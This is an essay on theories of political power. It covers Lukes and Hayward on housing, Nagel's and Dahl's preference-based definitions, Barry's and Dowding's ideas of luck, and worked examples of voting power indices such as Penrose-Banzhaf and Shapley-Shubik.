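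To say that Mill had this power is to criticise the marriage law. Parliament was responsible for the law, but Mill had the power under it. If he never used that power, he could not be responsible for using it. He was responsible for *not* using it, and deserved praise for that, but only because he could have used it.

Lukes also holds that agents can have power they never exercise, and power whose effects they do not intend. He describes assigning responsibility as only part of what people do when they attribute power. He ties power to responsibility more closely than most writers do, but he is committed only to the modest version of Wagner's claim.

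### Lukes and Hayward on housing

Lukes developed his view in *Nobody to Shoot*, a dialogue with the political scientist Clarissa Hayward. The title comes from John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, in which a tenant farmer threatens to shoot the driver who has come to bulldoze his house. The driver says his orders come from the bank, which gets its own orders from the East. When the farmer asks whom he can shoot, the driver answers that there may be nobody to shoot.

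Lukes and Hayward disagree about whether there is power in such a case. Their main example is the shortage of decent, affordable housing for poor and Black residents of older American cities. Lukes thinks landlords who discriminate have power, as do officials who could make a difference but don't. Where the shortage results from many people each pursuing their own interests, he thinks the explanation is structural and the word "power" doesn't apply. In his view, a person has power only if they could act otherwise.

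Hayward objects that this view leaves out too much. Most people would blame a landlord who turns away Black tenants, but few would blame a family for moving to the suburbs. Yet when many middle-class white families and industry left, the cities lost much of their tax base just as large numbers of Black people were arriving from the South. Nobody planned the combined result, but it depended on policies that people had made and could change, particularly those that let suburbs set their own zoning rules and spend their taxes on their own residents.

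Government mortgage insurance had also helped to produce the pattern. From its start until the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration's programme insured mortgages on nearly a third of new American housing, and less than 2 per cent of those mortgages went to African Americans. The agency favoured segregated neighbourhoods, so it helped many white families buy houses and gave them a financial reason to keep their neighbourhoods segregated. By 2008, when Hayward was writing, no government agency discriminated in this way, but the houses and their owners' financial interest in segregation remained. A suburban official who wanted to permit cheap apartments answered to voters who owned homes, while the people who would have rented the apartments lived elsewhere and could not vote for her.

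Hayward counts these arrangements as part of the power some residents have over others, even if nobody now living is to blame. She adopts the philosopher Iris Young's idea of political responsibility, which people share when they contribute to an outcome together. It obliges them to help change the outcome, whether or not they did anything wrong.

This is a problem for the strong version whichever kind of responsibility it refers to. If it refers to blame, it conflicts with Hayward's use of the word "power" for something else, which people understand. If it refers to shared political responsibility, the family that moved to the suburbs shares that responsibility with thousands of others. But it is strange to say that the family had the power to keep the city solvent, because it could not have done so by staying.

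Lukes seems to be right on the narrower question of whether structures themselves have power. A zoning rule cannot choose what to do, and we can say everything Hayward wants to say about it by explaining how it gives suburban voters the power to keep others out. Hayward worries that people who don't describe such rules in terms of power will overlook them. They might, but people who spoke only of the rules could also overlook the voters.

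Lukes himself worries that officials will blame "the system" for what they could have prevented. He discusses Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. The Defense Department hesitated to send combat troops without the consent of Louisiana's governor. Paul McHale, an assistant secretary of defense, said the department could physically have sent them to enforce the law, but asked whether anyone would have wanted that on their conscience. Meanwhile, a sheriff in Michigan sent food, medical supplies and a rescue team, ignoring his own governor's plea to wait for a formal request.

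Lukes takes the quarrel over Katrina as evidence that people cannot settle where power lies from the facts alone, because they disagree about which constraints are binding. He is right about legal powers. But McHale agreed with his critics about what the troops could physically have done, and disagreed about whether the department should have done it, and so whether it deserved blame.

### Power without blame, and what Wagner got right

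Abizadeh goes further than Lukes in separating power from blame. He describes a small businessman who wants low taxes but cannot leave his town for family reasons. Hundreds of others like him could leave, and the government keeps taxes low so that they stay. If these businesses came to need educated workers, their owners would all prefer higher taxes to pay for schools, and the government would raise taxes. The man who cannot leave gets what he wants in both cases because he wants the same thing as those who can. Abizadeh counts this as power, although the man's wishes do not cause the outcome, and suspects it would be wrong to resent him for it.

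If Abizadeh is right about this man, the strong version is plainly false. But it is doubtful that the man has any power over taxes, because they would stay low if he alone came to want them higher. Abizadeh's three assassins are a more persuasive example, since each of them pushes the car. He adds that people who are not decisive may have an excuse, because they may have been unable to prevent the outcome. Here he treats how much power someone had as evidence about how much to blame them, which it could not be if the two were the same.

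The modest version holds, including for joint acts. Lukes says that when many causes combine, we pick some out by telling a story relevant to our purpose. After the unanimous no vote, one newspaper might report that the chair defeated the proposal and another that the members did. Both reports are consistent with the rule and the votes, since the chair's vote was enough to defeat it and so were the members' two votes. An editor who chooses between the reports is largely choosing whom to hold responsible, as Wagner thought.

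But the editor's choice has limits. Suppose Member 2 had voted yes, and only the chair and Member 1 had voted no. A report that Member 1 had defeated the proposal would be false, no matter how much he deserved blame for wanting to defeat it.

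## Preferences as causes in Nagel's definition and Dahl's revision, 1975 to 1976

Wanting a proposal to fail does not make someone the cause of its failure, but sometimes the wish changes what other people do. Suppose a legislature is about to pass a farm bill. Legislative leaders learn that the president dislikes the bill, expect a veto they could not override, and drop it. The president has not threatened anyone or vetoed the bill. Yet it would have become law if he had liked it, so it is hard to deny that he influenced the outcome.

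Friedrich (1937), in *Constitutional Government and Politics*, called this the rule of anticipated reactions. He thought that most influence produces no visible change in anyone's conduct, because people adjust beforehand to the reactions they expect. His example was British foreign policy. Sir Eyre Crowe, a Foreign Office official, had said that public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich replied that officials considered almost daily how Parliament and the public would take each move. They seldom had to reverse a policy because they had already avoided those that would have got them into trouble.

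Friedrich gave a more serious example from 1914. Lord Grey, the British foreign secretary, hesitated to make clear that Britain would fight beside France and Russia, because he believed that Liberal opinion would then force the cabinet to resign. Some, including the French president, Raymond Poincaré, considered this hesitation a major cause of the war. Friedrich called the public's influence on Grey "of the most fatal sort", although the public had not yet done anything.

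Since such influence leaves few traces, Friedrich suggested looking for reversals. If an actor has once forced a government to reverse a decision, that actor probably also influenced many decisions that were never reversed. This is sensible, because officials embarrassed once over Venezuela could learn what to avoid for years. But the absence of reversals doesn't show whether the public has influence, since a government that has never changed course may be either ignoring the public or anticipating it perfectly.

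### Influence without an act

Dahl's 1957 measure, M, counts only the difference that A's acts make. Suppose legislators are 90 per cent likely to drop the farm bill if they think the president dislikes it, and 10 per cent likely if they think he likes it. Once they know he dislikes it, an explicit threat may add nothing, in which case M for the threat is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The president could still change their minds by announcing that he would sign the bill, so M does detect a power he has not used. But it misses the influence he has already had, because he has not done anything that a researcher could attribute it to.

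Legislators may not be responding to any earlier act by the president, such as a veto of a similar bill last year. A new president may never have vetoed anything, and legislators may guess his opinion from his party or home state.

Jack Nagel, a student of Dahl's, raised this problem against him in *Some questions about the concept of power* (1968). Dahl's conditions required a positive act by A and a demonstrable connection between A and B. Nagel argued that they exclude influence through anticipated reactions and through the manipulation of information. At that stage he proposed only to modify the economist John Harsanyi's extension of Dahl's concept, which had added the costs of using power.

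In *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975), Nagel replaced A's act with A's preference. He proposed that power is an actual or potential causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. The outcome may be another person's behaviour, so the definition covers power over people as well as power over laws or prices. Under this definition, a president whose dislike of a bill affects its fate has power over that outcome, whether the dislike takes effect through a veto, a threat or the legislators' knowledge of it.

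The preference must be a cause of the outcome. Dahl's chameleon, the senator who always guesses the majority's view and votes with it, has no power on this definition, because what he wants has no effect on what the Senate does. Nor does the president have power over the dropping of the bill if he likes it but the legislators wrongly infer from his party that he opposes it. They drop the bill because of their mistaken belief, and his preference plays no part. The same would be true of the British public in 1914 if Grey had misjudged what it wanted, though Friedrich wrote that considered opinion agreed with Grey about the cabinet.

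Nagel's definition is not quite the same as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences, though Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, treats the two as equivalent. In Dahl's example, a father wants his son to stay at home and the boy goes swimming for that reason. The father's preference causes the outcome, but the outcome is the opposite of the one he wanted. A measure based on Nagel's definition therefore needs a plus or minus sign, as Dahl's M did.

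### Diagrams and coefficients

Nagel proposed estimating power with causal diagrams. In these diagrams, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, and a coefficient on the arrow estimates how much the effect changes when that cause changes and the others stay the same.

In an invented example, a researcher studies many building projects in a city. For each one, she records how much the mayor wanted it, how much the largest bank wanted it, and how much the city spent on it. She calculates correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two sets of figures move together. The correlation with spending is 0.7 for the mayor's wishes and 0.5 for the bank's. The correlation between the mayor's wishes and the bank's is also 0.5.

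Write m for the coefficient on the arrow from the mayor's wishes to spending, and b for the bank's. Each party's correlation with spending is its own direct effect plus a part that reflects its agreement with the other:

0.7 = m + 0.5b

0.5 = b + 0.5m

The solution is m = 0.6 and b = 0.2. If the mayor's wishes stay the same and the bank's rise by one standard deviation (a common measure of variation), spending rises by 0.2 of its own standard deviation. The other 0.3 of the correlation between the bank's wishes and spending comes from the bank's tendency to want what the mayor wants. The bank may be lucky in Brian Barry's sense, getting what it wants without having to act. Or it may have persuaded the mayor to want the same thing, in which case the 0.3 is part of its influence.

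| Why the mayor and the bank tend to agree | Mayor's total influence | Bank's total influence |
|---|---|---|
| A third party persuaded both | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The bank persuaded the mayor | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| The mayor persuaded the bank | 0.7 | 0.2 |

All three rows fit the same correlations. Columbia Public Health's guide *Path Analysis* explains that the same data can fit many causal patterns, so a researcher needs a theory of what causes what before she starts. In New Haven, Domhoff and Dahl disagreed about what caused what. If the mayor and the bank had always wanted exactly the same thing, a researcher could not have separated their effects at all, and redevelopment in New Haven came close to this.

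The statistician David Freedman (1997), in *From Association to Causation via Regression*, thought that such models had largely failed in the social sciences. He wrote that they neglect the difficulty of establishing causes and that their mathematics tends to hide their assumptions. The assumptions are easy to see with two actors but would be much harder to see with twenty. It is also easy to leave out an actor. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page criticised research linking American public opinion to government policy for not allowing for the preferences of the wealthy or of organised interest groups, who may want much the same as the public and may be the ones whose wishes affect policy.

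These faults in the estimates are serious, but counting people's visible actions has a worse fault when others anticipate their reactions. In Dür's example, the European Commission probably considers how farm lobbies will react before it proposes a reform of European farm policy. If it proposes only what they can accept, they have little reason to lobby, and a researcher who judges influence by lobbying will conclude that they have hardly any influence. A researcher following Nagel would instead ask whether the Commission would have made different proposals if the farmers had wanted something else. Answering that might require interviewing officials, and Dür warns that officials like to claim they are free of outside influence.

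### Dahl changes his definition

Dahl accepted his student Nagel's point and, in the third edition of his textbook *Modern Political Analysis* (1976), revised his definition of influence so that A's preferences lead to the change in B's behaviour. According to Baldwin, Dahl said that he was responding to Nagel's book and that the main advantage of the change was to make Friedrich's rule easier to take into account. Baldwin calls this the one major revision in the textbook's six editions, published between 1963 and 2003.

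Baldwin is right to set the new definition apart, because it changes which cases count as influence. Under it, a legislature that drops a bill to suit a silent president is clearly responding to his influence. But a central bank that raises interest rates for domestic reasons has no influence over a borrower abroad if it has no preference about him, however much it harms him. The definition therefore largely answers Lukes's objection about accidental influence. Yet in his guide to further reading, Lukes dismissed Nagel's book as a study of influence and not of power. Baldwin complains that Lukes gave no explanation. The dismissal is hard to justify, since Nagel's definition covers potential relations as well as actual ones.

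Dahl later argued for defining power and interests separately. One could say the same about preferences, so the revision fits poorly with that argument. But including preferences let Dahl describe the silent president's influence, which he could not do with a definition based on acts.

### Whose preferences matter

Wagner had also explained outcomes by preferences, but mainly by those of the people around the supposedly powerful actor. In the farm bill example, these are the legislators, who might have passed the bill and dared the president to veto it if they had wanted to embarrass him before an election. Nagel instead defines power as the causal link from the actor's own preference, here the president's, to the outcome.

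The two accounts are compatible. On the board of three, the chair's effect on the result grew when Member 2 began voting yes on everything. If the chair votes as he prefers, the link from his preference to the result gets stronger too. Member 2's preferences therefore help explain its strength, as Wagner's argument requires. But the link still exists, so someone who wants a proposal passed has good reason to care what the chair wants.

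Nagel's definition is thus less of a preference view than it appears. It replaces the actor's actions, which Dahl had used, with the actor's preferences, but it still defines power by the difference those preferences make.

### Indifferent actors and borrowed wishes

If power means that an actor's preference causes the outcome, an actor with no preference seems to have no power. Suppose the members propose to repaint the boardroom and the chair has no opinion. He can still block the proposal, so it would be odd to say that he has no power over the colour of the walls.

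The word "potential" covers this case. If the chair came to dislike the proposal, it would fail, so his preferences are a potential cause of the result. His indifference may also be an actual cause. The members may have proposed repainting because they knew he wouldn't mind, and left the carpet alone because they knew he was fond of it. Indifference is then one point on the scale from hostile to keen, and it can affect what people do as much as any other point.

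Preferences that come from somebody else are a harder case. Suppose the chair wants whatever his adviser wants, because she talks to him before every meeting. Her preferences cause his, and his vote settles the matter whenever the members disagree. Under Nagel's definition, both have power, which is right because a cause can itself have a cause. The definition also addresses Lukes's worry about people who shape what others want. A robber who could make the shopkeeper glad to hand over the money would have power over him, because the robber's own wish would still be the reason the money changed hands.

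But the chair's share of the power depends on what would happen if he disagreed with his adviser. If he would vote his own way, she has power only as long as she can persuade him. If she could always persuade him again before the meeting, his change of mind would not affect the result. A claim about potential power therefore has to specify how other people may respond to the new preference, which Nagel's short definition does not do.

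People's preferences can also depend on the outcomes they expect. Suppose Member 1 grows tired of losing and sincerely stops wanting anything the chair would block. The board then adopts nearly everything he wants. His preferences follow the outcomes, as the chameleon senator's did, although the senator was pretending. A researcher who assumes that Member 1's preferences cause the outcomes will credit him with power he doesn't have.

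### The kindly master

The hardest case comes from Pettit, who describes a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him and never wishes to. The slave marries whom he likes and spends his days as he pleases. Pettit holds that the master still dominates him, because the master could interfere whenever he chose. He developed this idea as "anti-power" in 1996 and called it freedom as non-domination in 1997. On this view, a free person is not subject to anyone's unchecked power to interfere.

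A researcher who looked only for actual effects might report that this master had no power. He always wants the slave to do as the slave likes, so his preferences never vary, and the researcher cannot calculate how the slave's life changes when they do. Dahl's 1957 measure does better if it covers orders the master never gives, because the slave would obey them. To do as well, Nagel's definition needs the word "potential", which covers the effects the master's preferences would have if they changed. For example, the slave would stay unmarried if the master came to want that.

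The word "potential" saves the definition only if we limit what we imagine changing. If a beggar became king, the beggar's preferences would also determine what happened to the slave, but nobody thinks this gives the beggar power now. We should therefore imagine changes only in what the actor wants, not in the actor's legal rights, resources or position. The master then has power over the slave's marriage and the beggar has none.

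We must also decide how many people's preferences to change at once. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, objects that citizens need the power to resist their government if it is not to dominate them, and that a people with that much power could also dominate any individual. If every citizen came to want one man ruined, he would probably be ruined, but probably nothing would happen if only his neighbour wanted it. On Nagel's definition, the people as a whole therefore have potential power over the man, while the neighbour has little or none. It is a separate question whether the people count as a single actor, since a crowd has no one to make decisions for it. Simpson's argument is stronger where citizens already have some way of acting together, such as a militia, than where they are strangers to one another.

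In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (2008), Ian Carter, another critic of the republican view, asks whether it identifies anything the liberal view does not already cover. The doubt is reasonable when it concerns freedom. If the slave's position is wrong because his master might turn cruel, a theory of freedom as non-interference can take that risk into account. But a critic who says this has to grant that the master *could* turn cruel and get his way. Republicans and their critics disagree about whether this power makes the slave unfree even when the master does not use it.

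If "potential" is understood in this way, Nagel's definition comes close to Gilabert's, which rests on what an agent can bring about voluntarily. The two still differ over a president whose dislike of a bill becomes known against his will, because he has influenced the legislature without choosing to. But the kindly master's power is an ability on either account, and we can find evidence of this power without waiting for him to change. The law may set out what an owner can forbid, and a harsh son on a neighbouring estate may have inherited his father's slaves, with the same legal rights and very different wishes.

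## Luck, success and the dispute over voting power since 1980

The slave with the kindly master gets what he wants, but only because his master allows it. In a 1980 article, "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?", Brian Barry proposed terms for such cases. An actor's success is how often it gets what it wants, whatever the reason. Lukes and Haglund quote his definition of luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying". Any increase in that probability from trying is the actor's decisiveness, so success is luck plus decisiveness.

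Countries can be lucky in this sense too. In Lukes and Haglund's example, if Mexico's interests match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful. The Taliban were lucky for as long as their interests suited the United States.

It is not always obvious whether someone got what he wanted. Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, notes that a man who hands his wallet to a gunman and survives has in one sense succeeded, because he wanted to live. In that sense the shopkeeper who opened his safe also succeeded. Success is easier to judge in a vote, because we can ask whether the result was the one a person voted for.

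### How much of success is luck

On the board of three, a proposal needs the votes of the chair and at least one of the two members. Suppose again that each person is as likely to want a proposal as not, independently of the others, and votes accordingly. A proposal the chair wants passes three times in four, and one he doesn't want always fails, so he succeeds with probability (3/4 + 1)/2 = 7/8. A member who wants a proposal gets it half the time, and a member who doesn't want it sees it fail three times in four, so he succeeds with probability (1/2 + 3/4)/2 = 5/8.

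How much of this is luck depends on what "without trying" means. If a coin toss replaced someone's vote, his wishes would have no effect on the result, and he would get his way half the time. Everyone's luck is then 1/2, which leaves the chair with a decisiveness of 3/8 and each member with 1/8.

Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011), in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*, report that the economists Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano divide success differently, calling a voter lucky when he gets his way and his own vote made no difference. The chair's vote makes a difference unless both members vote no, so he is decisive with probability 3/4. If both vote no, the proposal fails whatever he does, and half the time he wanted it to fail, so his luck is 1/8. Member 1 is decisive only when the chair votes yes and Member 2 votes no, which has probability 1/4. He is lucky when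 he and the chair both vote no or when all three vote yes, which together have probability 3/8.

| | Success | Luck and decisiveness, if luck means not trying | Luck and decisiveness, if luck means that one's vote made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 7/8 | 1/2 + 3/8 | 1/8 + 3/4 |
| Each member | 5/8 | 1/2 + 1/8 | 3/8 + 1/4 |

By Laruelle and Valenciano's count, three-fifths of a member's success is luck, but only a seventh of the chair's.

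For Barry, an actor's power is the range of opposition within which he is decisive. Barry did not equate power with decisiveness itself, because decisiveness varies with what other people want. The chair's power therefore stays the same when Member 2 comes to favour every proposal.

Keith Dowding tried to make this more exact. He defined an actor's power as the probability of getting what he wants, if he acts, across all possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in other actors' preferences. The rules and the actor's own resources and wishes stay fixed. On this definition, a change in what other people want can alter an actor's luck and decisiveness but not his power.

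The two members' wishes can combine in four ways, which we weight equally. A chair who wants a proposal to pass gets his way in three of them, and a chair who wants it to fail gets his way in all four. Taken literally, Dowding's definition therefore gives the chair more power over proposals he dislikes. The average, 7/8, is the chair's rate of success, which still includes his luck. By the same definition, someone whose vote nobody counted would have a power of 1/2. To remove the luck, one has to do as Barry did and subtract what the actor would have got without acting.

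### Systematic luck

Dowding argued that some groups get what they want "without having to act because of the way society is structured", and he called this systematic luck. He also warned against a "blame fallacy", the inference that if some people are powerless, someone powerful must be stopping them. The powerless may instead be unable to organise.

Dowding's main example was capitalists. He followed the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who argued that governments facing elections and thinking in the short term will not move to a socialist economy. Capitalists therefore don't need to do anything to prevent it. They may be powerful as well as just lucky, and Dowding proposed to test this by seeing whether they can respond when someone challenges their interests.

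Dowding also thought that property developers were lucky where most local people accepted their plans. This could describe New Haven, where the largest bank and Yale wanted much the same redevelopment as the mayor. But the bank won its dispute with the city over who would own the bank's site, so on that occasion at least it could get its way against opposition.

Lukes and Haglund object that capitalists constrain politicians just by doing business. A government's chances of re-election depend heavily on how capitalists behave, whether or not they have any political aim. Their power also varies with past political choices, as comparing welfare provision in Scandinavia and other countries suggests. Someone's power may also be the reason a group fails to organise. American workers find it hard to form unions partly because the law imposes only mild penalties on companies that punish them for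 trying, and because companies can afford to outlast them.

They also complain that luck explains nothing. Winning a lottery once may be luck, they argue, but if outcomes regularly match a group's interests, that needs an explanation, and calling it chance or fate doesn't provide one.

That complaint is only partly fair. An outsider who always agrees with the board's chair gets what he wants 7/8 of the time, as often as the chair does, because of the voting rule and their shared tastes. Calling him lucky adds only that he did nothing to bring the results about. Dowding likewise explained the capitalists' success by elections and short time horizons, and used "luck" to describe that kind of success. But the reason the two men agree also matters. If the outsider picked the chair for the chair's tastes, he has power over the board.

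Lukes and Haglund have the better argument about capitalists. If politicians avoid a policy because investment would fall, the policy depends on what investors would do, which is a case of anticipated reactions. It is less clear that each investor has power. Abizadeh's small businessman, who cannot leave town but benefits from the low taxes that keep others there, is systematically lucky in Dowding's sense. In 2025 Abizadeh counted the same man as powerful, so part of this dispute is about which cases to call power.

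### The Penrose-Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices

The statistician Lionel Penrose devised a measure of decisiveness for committees in 1946. According to Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, almost nobody writing on voting power noticed, and others kept reinventing it, including John Banzhaf in 1965 and Barry in 1980. Barry's decisiveness equals Penrose's measure and is half of Banzhaf's. Felsenthal and Machover find this ironic, because Barry had dismissed Banzhaf's index as a "gimmick".

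The Penrose-Banzhaf measure, in its modern form, counts swings. A voter has a swing in a group of yes votes if the group is enough to pass a proposal but would not be enough without him. With n voters, each voter belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible groups, and the measure is

Penrose-Banzhaf measure = number of swings / 2ⁿ⁻¹

On the board, each person belongs to four groups. The chair has a swing in three of his (with Member 1, with Member 2 and with both), so his measure is 3/4. Member 1 has a swing only in the group he forms with the chair alone, so his measure is 1/4, as is Member 2's. These are also the values of Dahl's M when everyone is equally likely to vote yes or no.

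Shapley and Shubik's 1954 index is instead the share of possible orders of arrival in which a voter completes the winning group. The chair does so when he arrives second or third, which happens in four of the six orders, and each member does so in one. The index is therefore 2/3 for the chair and 1/6 for each member, the same as for Riker's three voters.

The two indices use the same swings but weight them differently. If a group has s voters, a swing in it adds

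(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!

to the Shapley-Shubik index, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The chair's swing in the group of all three counts for 1/3, and his swings in the groups of two count for 1/6 each. In the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, each of the three counts for 1/4.

We can also derive the weights from how people are likely to vote. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure assumes that each person votes by an independent coin toss. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg describe an alternative in which everyone has the same probability p of voting yes, and p is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. People then tend to vote the same way, because p is high for some proposals and low for others. The chair is decisive with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which averages 2/3, and a member with probability p(1 − p), which averages 1/6. These averages are the Shapley-Shubik values. On this interpretation, the indices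 differ in how strongly they assume people's opinions are correlated, though neither uses anyone's actual preferences.

### Influence and shares of a prize

Felsenthal, a political scientist, and Machover, a mathematician, think that such derivations do not really justify the Shapley-Shubik index. In their view, the two indices measure different things: a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes, which they call I-power, and the share a voter can expect of a prize that the winners divide, which they call P-power.

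Influence matters to people who care about policy. They vote on the merits of a proposal, and its passage affects everyone, however they voted. The idea of influence makes sense even with a secret ballot, and the Penrose-Banzhaf measure expresses each person's influence as a probability. The board members' probabilities add up to 5/4, and the total can exceed 1 because more than one member can be decisive in the same vote.

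People who want to be on the winning side, for example to obtain ministries, care about their share of the prize. They have to bargain and make binding agreements, so they need to know how the others voted. If the winners on the board get 60,000 dollars to divide, then by the Shapley-Shubik index the chair can expect 40,000 on average and each member 10,000. Felsenthal and Machover consider the index a serious attempt to measure such shares, but they think nobody has a fully satisfactory measure, because theorists have not settled how several people will divide a prize.

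Confusing the two can lead to bad advice. The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis criticised a calculation for the European Union's Council of Ministers, which then had fifteen members. It gave four Mediterranean governments a combined total of about 0.32 of the influence if they voted separately, but only 0.247 if they voted as a bloc. Garrett and Tsebelis asked why the four would ever vote as a bloc if doing so reduced their power.

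The figures came from a version of the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, scaled so that everyone's values add up to 1. They aren't shares of a prize, as the question assumes. Felsenthal and Machover calculated that the bloc would be decisive with probability 0.355, while the four governments' separate probabilities add up to 0.325. The bloc's share fell even though its influence was considerable, and other governments can also gain influence when a bloc forms. Felsenthal and Machover also warn that the sum of the separate probabilities doesn't measure the four governments' joint influence, so the comparison is only rough.

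### An index based on getting one's way

Garrett and Tsebelis's larger complaint was that the indices ignore what voters want and the procedures through which they make decisions. In 1999 Bernard Steunenberg, Dieter Schmidtchen and Christian Koboldt tried to meet it with a strategic power index. They modelled a decision as a game in which each player has an ideal policy and acts rationally to get as close to it as possible. They then calculated the average distance between a player's ideal and the outcome over many possible combinations of preferences, and compared it with the average distance for a dummy, someone with similar preferences but no say:

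strategic power = (dummy's distance − player's distance) / dummy's distance

If the board only votes on proposals from outside, each proposal either passes or fails. We can call the distance 0 when a person gets his way and 1 when he doesn't. At even chances, the dummy's average distance is 1/2 and the chair's is 1/8. The chair's strategic power is therefore (1/2 − 1/8)/(1/2) = 3/4, and each member's is 1/4. Felsenthal and Machover proved that in symmetrical cases like this the strategic index is the Penrose-Banzhaf measure multiplied by a constant, which here is 1.

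When each voter is equally likely to vote for or against, independently of the others, success equals 1/2 plus half the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, so a ranking by success is also a ranking by influence. This no longer holds when some people's preferences resemble others'. Napel and Widgrén (2002), in *Strategic Power Revisited*, give the example of four boys, the eldest of whom proposes what to do each afternoon, subject to a majority vote of the other three. His little brother may come along but has no vote. Because the brothers often like the same things, the little brother is usually happier with the choice than the boys who vote. The strategic index therefore assigns him more power than it assigns the voters.

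Luxembourg was once in a similar position. Under the Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community, it had too few votes ever to be decisive. But it shared many views with Belgium and the Netherlands, so it often got what it wanted. When three new countries joined in 1973, Luxembourg's share of the votes fell, yet by the traditional indices it became more powerful. Napel and Widgrén conclude that Steunenberg and his colleagues had produced a useful measure of success but given it the wrong name.

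### The exchange of 2005

The economists Napel and Widgrén also thought that measures of power should take preferences into account. Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, argued that no measure of a player's power should refer to that player's own preferences. They took power to be a generic ability to affect the outcome through some course of action in some circumstances. In game theory, the players, their possible actions and the results of those actions make up a game form, which becomes a game when the players' preferences are added. Braham and Holler located power in the game form.

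One of their examples uses the same voting rule as the board. Suppose the chair needs one member's vote to obtain a prize, and offers Member 1 almost nothing for it. If Member 1 refuses, the chair will make the same offer to Member 2, who will accept because a little is better than nothing. Member 1 foresees this, so he accepts. Napel and Widgrén had said that such an offer deprives the members of the power their swings would normally give them. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg later applied the strategic index to a version in which the outcome is always the chair's ideal policy. The chair's distance from the outcome is then zero, and each member's equals a dummy's.

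| Measure | Chair | Each member |
|---|---|---|
| Penrose-Banzhaf | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Strategic index, proposals from outside | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Strategic index, take-it-or-leave-it offers by the chair | 1 | 0 |

Braham and Holler replied that being unwilling to do something is not the same as being unable to do it. They imagined Robinson Crusoe with a laptop on which he can read *Treasure Island* or watch a Wagner opera. He dislikes Wagner and always reads the book, but he is still able to watch the opera. Likewise, members who would never turn down a small payment are able to turn it down.

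Braham and Holler also argued that having an ability does not depend on using it. Salt is soluble even if nobody puts it in water, and Congress can override a veto by a two-thirds majority even if the president never vetoes anything. People also do not normally apply the idea of ability to wants. If someone has a phobia so severe that he cannot choose an action, Braham and Holler would remove the action from his list of possible actions. He then has less power, but only because the game form has changed.

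This is a good defence of abilities that people don't use, but it doesn't fully explain the board example. If the chair approaches Member 1 first, a refusal achieves nothing, because Member 2 will accept. Member 1's weakness comes from what Member 2 wants, and Braham and Holler set aside *other* players' preferences in a footnote. Only Member 2, if the chair came to him last, could stop the deal by refusing, and his own preference keeps him from doing so. Braham and Holler add that a member who didn't know whether the chair had already met with a refusal might hold out for more. They infer that the members are weak in bargaining because of what they know rather than their preferences.

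Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, replied that a player's options depend on how others will act, and so on what those others want. A player's own preferences can matter too, because others respond to them. Their example was Muammar Gaddafi, the ruler of Libya. How much he could buy with his oil money depended on whether other governments thought he wanted imported chemicals for weapons. When he changed his mind, the American government changed its response, and this changed his options.

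They also questioned the line between phobias and preferences. Someone with claustrophobia never takes the lift, and neither does someone determined to get more exercise. Braham and Holler would remove the lift from only the first person's options, although a strong dislike can shade gradually into a phobia. Napel and Widgrén preferred to weight each possibility by its likelihood. But a gradual boundary does not mean there is no difference. The person who wants exercise would take the lift if the stairs were on fire, while the person with claustrophobia might not be able to.

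Napel and Widgrén's strongest point was that establishing whether someone has power is different from measuring how much they have. A xenon isotope that hospitals use in lung scans can cause cancer, and so can plutonium, but plutonium is far more dangerous. Likewise, knowing that a voter would be decisive in some circumstances isn't enough to measure the voter's power. A measure has to weight those circumstances, and Napel and Widgrén saw no reason to give weight to ones that rational players would never bring about. The traditional indices also use weights, which correspond to coin tosses or random orders.

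Braham and Holler (2005), in *Power and Preferences Again*, continued the exchange in the same journal later that year.

### How far an outcome would shift

In their own measure, Napel and Widgrén capture influence rather than success by asking how far the outcome would move if a player's ideal policy moved slightly. Suppose three voters choose a policy between 0 and 1 by majority vote, and each wants it as close as possible to their own ideal. The middle ideal wins, because two of the three voters prefer it to anything lower and two prefer it to anything higher.

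Suppose Voter 2's ideal is 0.3 and Voter 3's is 0.7. If Voter 1's ideal is 0.5, the outcome is 0.5, and if his ideal moves to 0.51, so does the outcome. His power is the change in the outcome divided by the change in his ideal, or 0.01/0.01 = 1. If his ideal is 0.2, the outcome is 0.3. Moving his ideal to 0.21 does not change the outcome, so his power is 0.

These figures describe one set of preferences, so Napel and Widgrén average over many sets to judge the rule itself. If each voter's ideal is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each voter is in the middle a third of the time and so has an average power of 1/3.

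The measure resembles Nagel's definition of power as a causal relation between an actor's preferences and an outcome. It also raises a similar problem of deciding which changes in preferences to consider. If the voter at 0.2 came to want 0.9, the outcome would move from 0.3 to 0.7, so he has an ability that small changes don't reveal. Napel and Widgrén also suggest measuring the largest shift in the outcome that any change in a player's preferences could cause, but they don't say which measure is best.

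The measure can show the advantage of writing the proposals, which a count of swings leaves out. In another of their examples, five voters consider a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and four must accept it or the policy stays at 0. The voter with the second-lowest ideal limits what can pass. If his ideal is 0.2, he will accept anything up to 0.4, because 0.4 is as far from his ideal as 0 is. A proposer who wants 0.7 offers 0.4. If the voter's ideal moves to 0.21, the offer rises to 0.42, so the voter's power is 0.02/0.01 = 2. The proposer's power is 0, because a small change in his own ideal does not change the offer.

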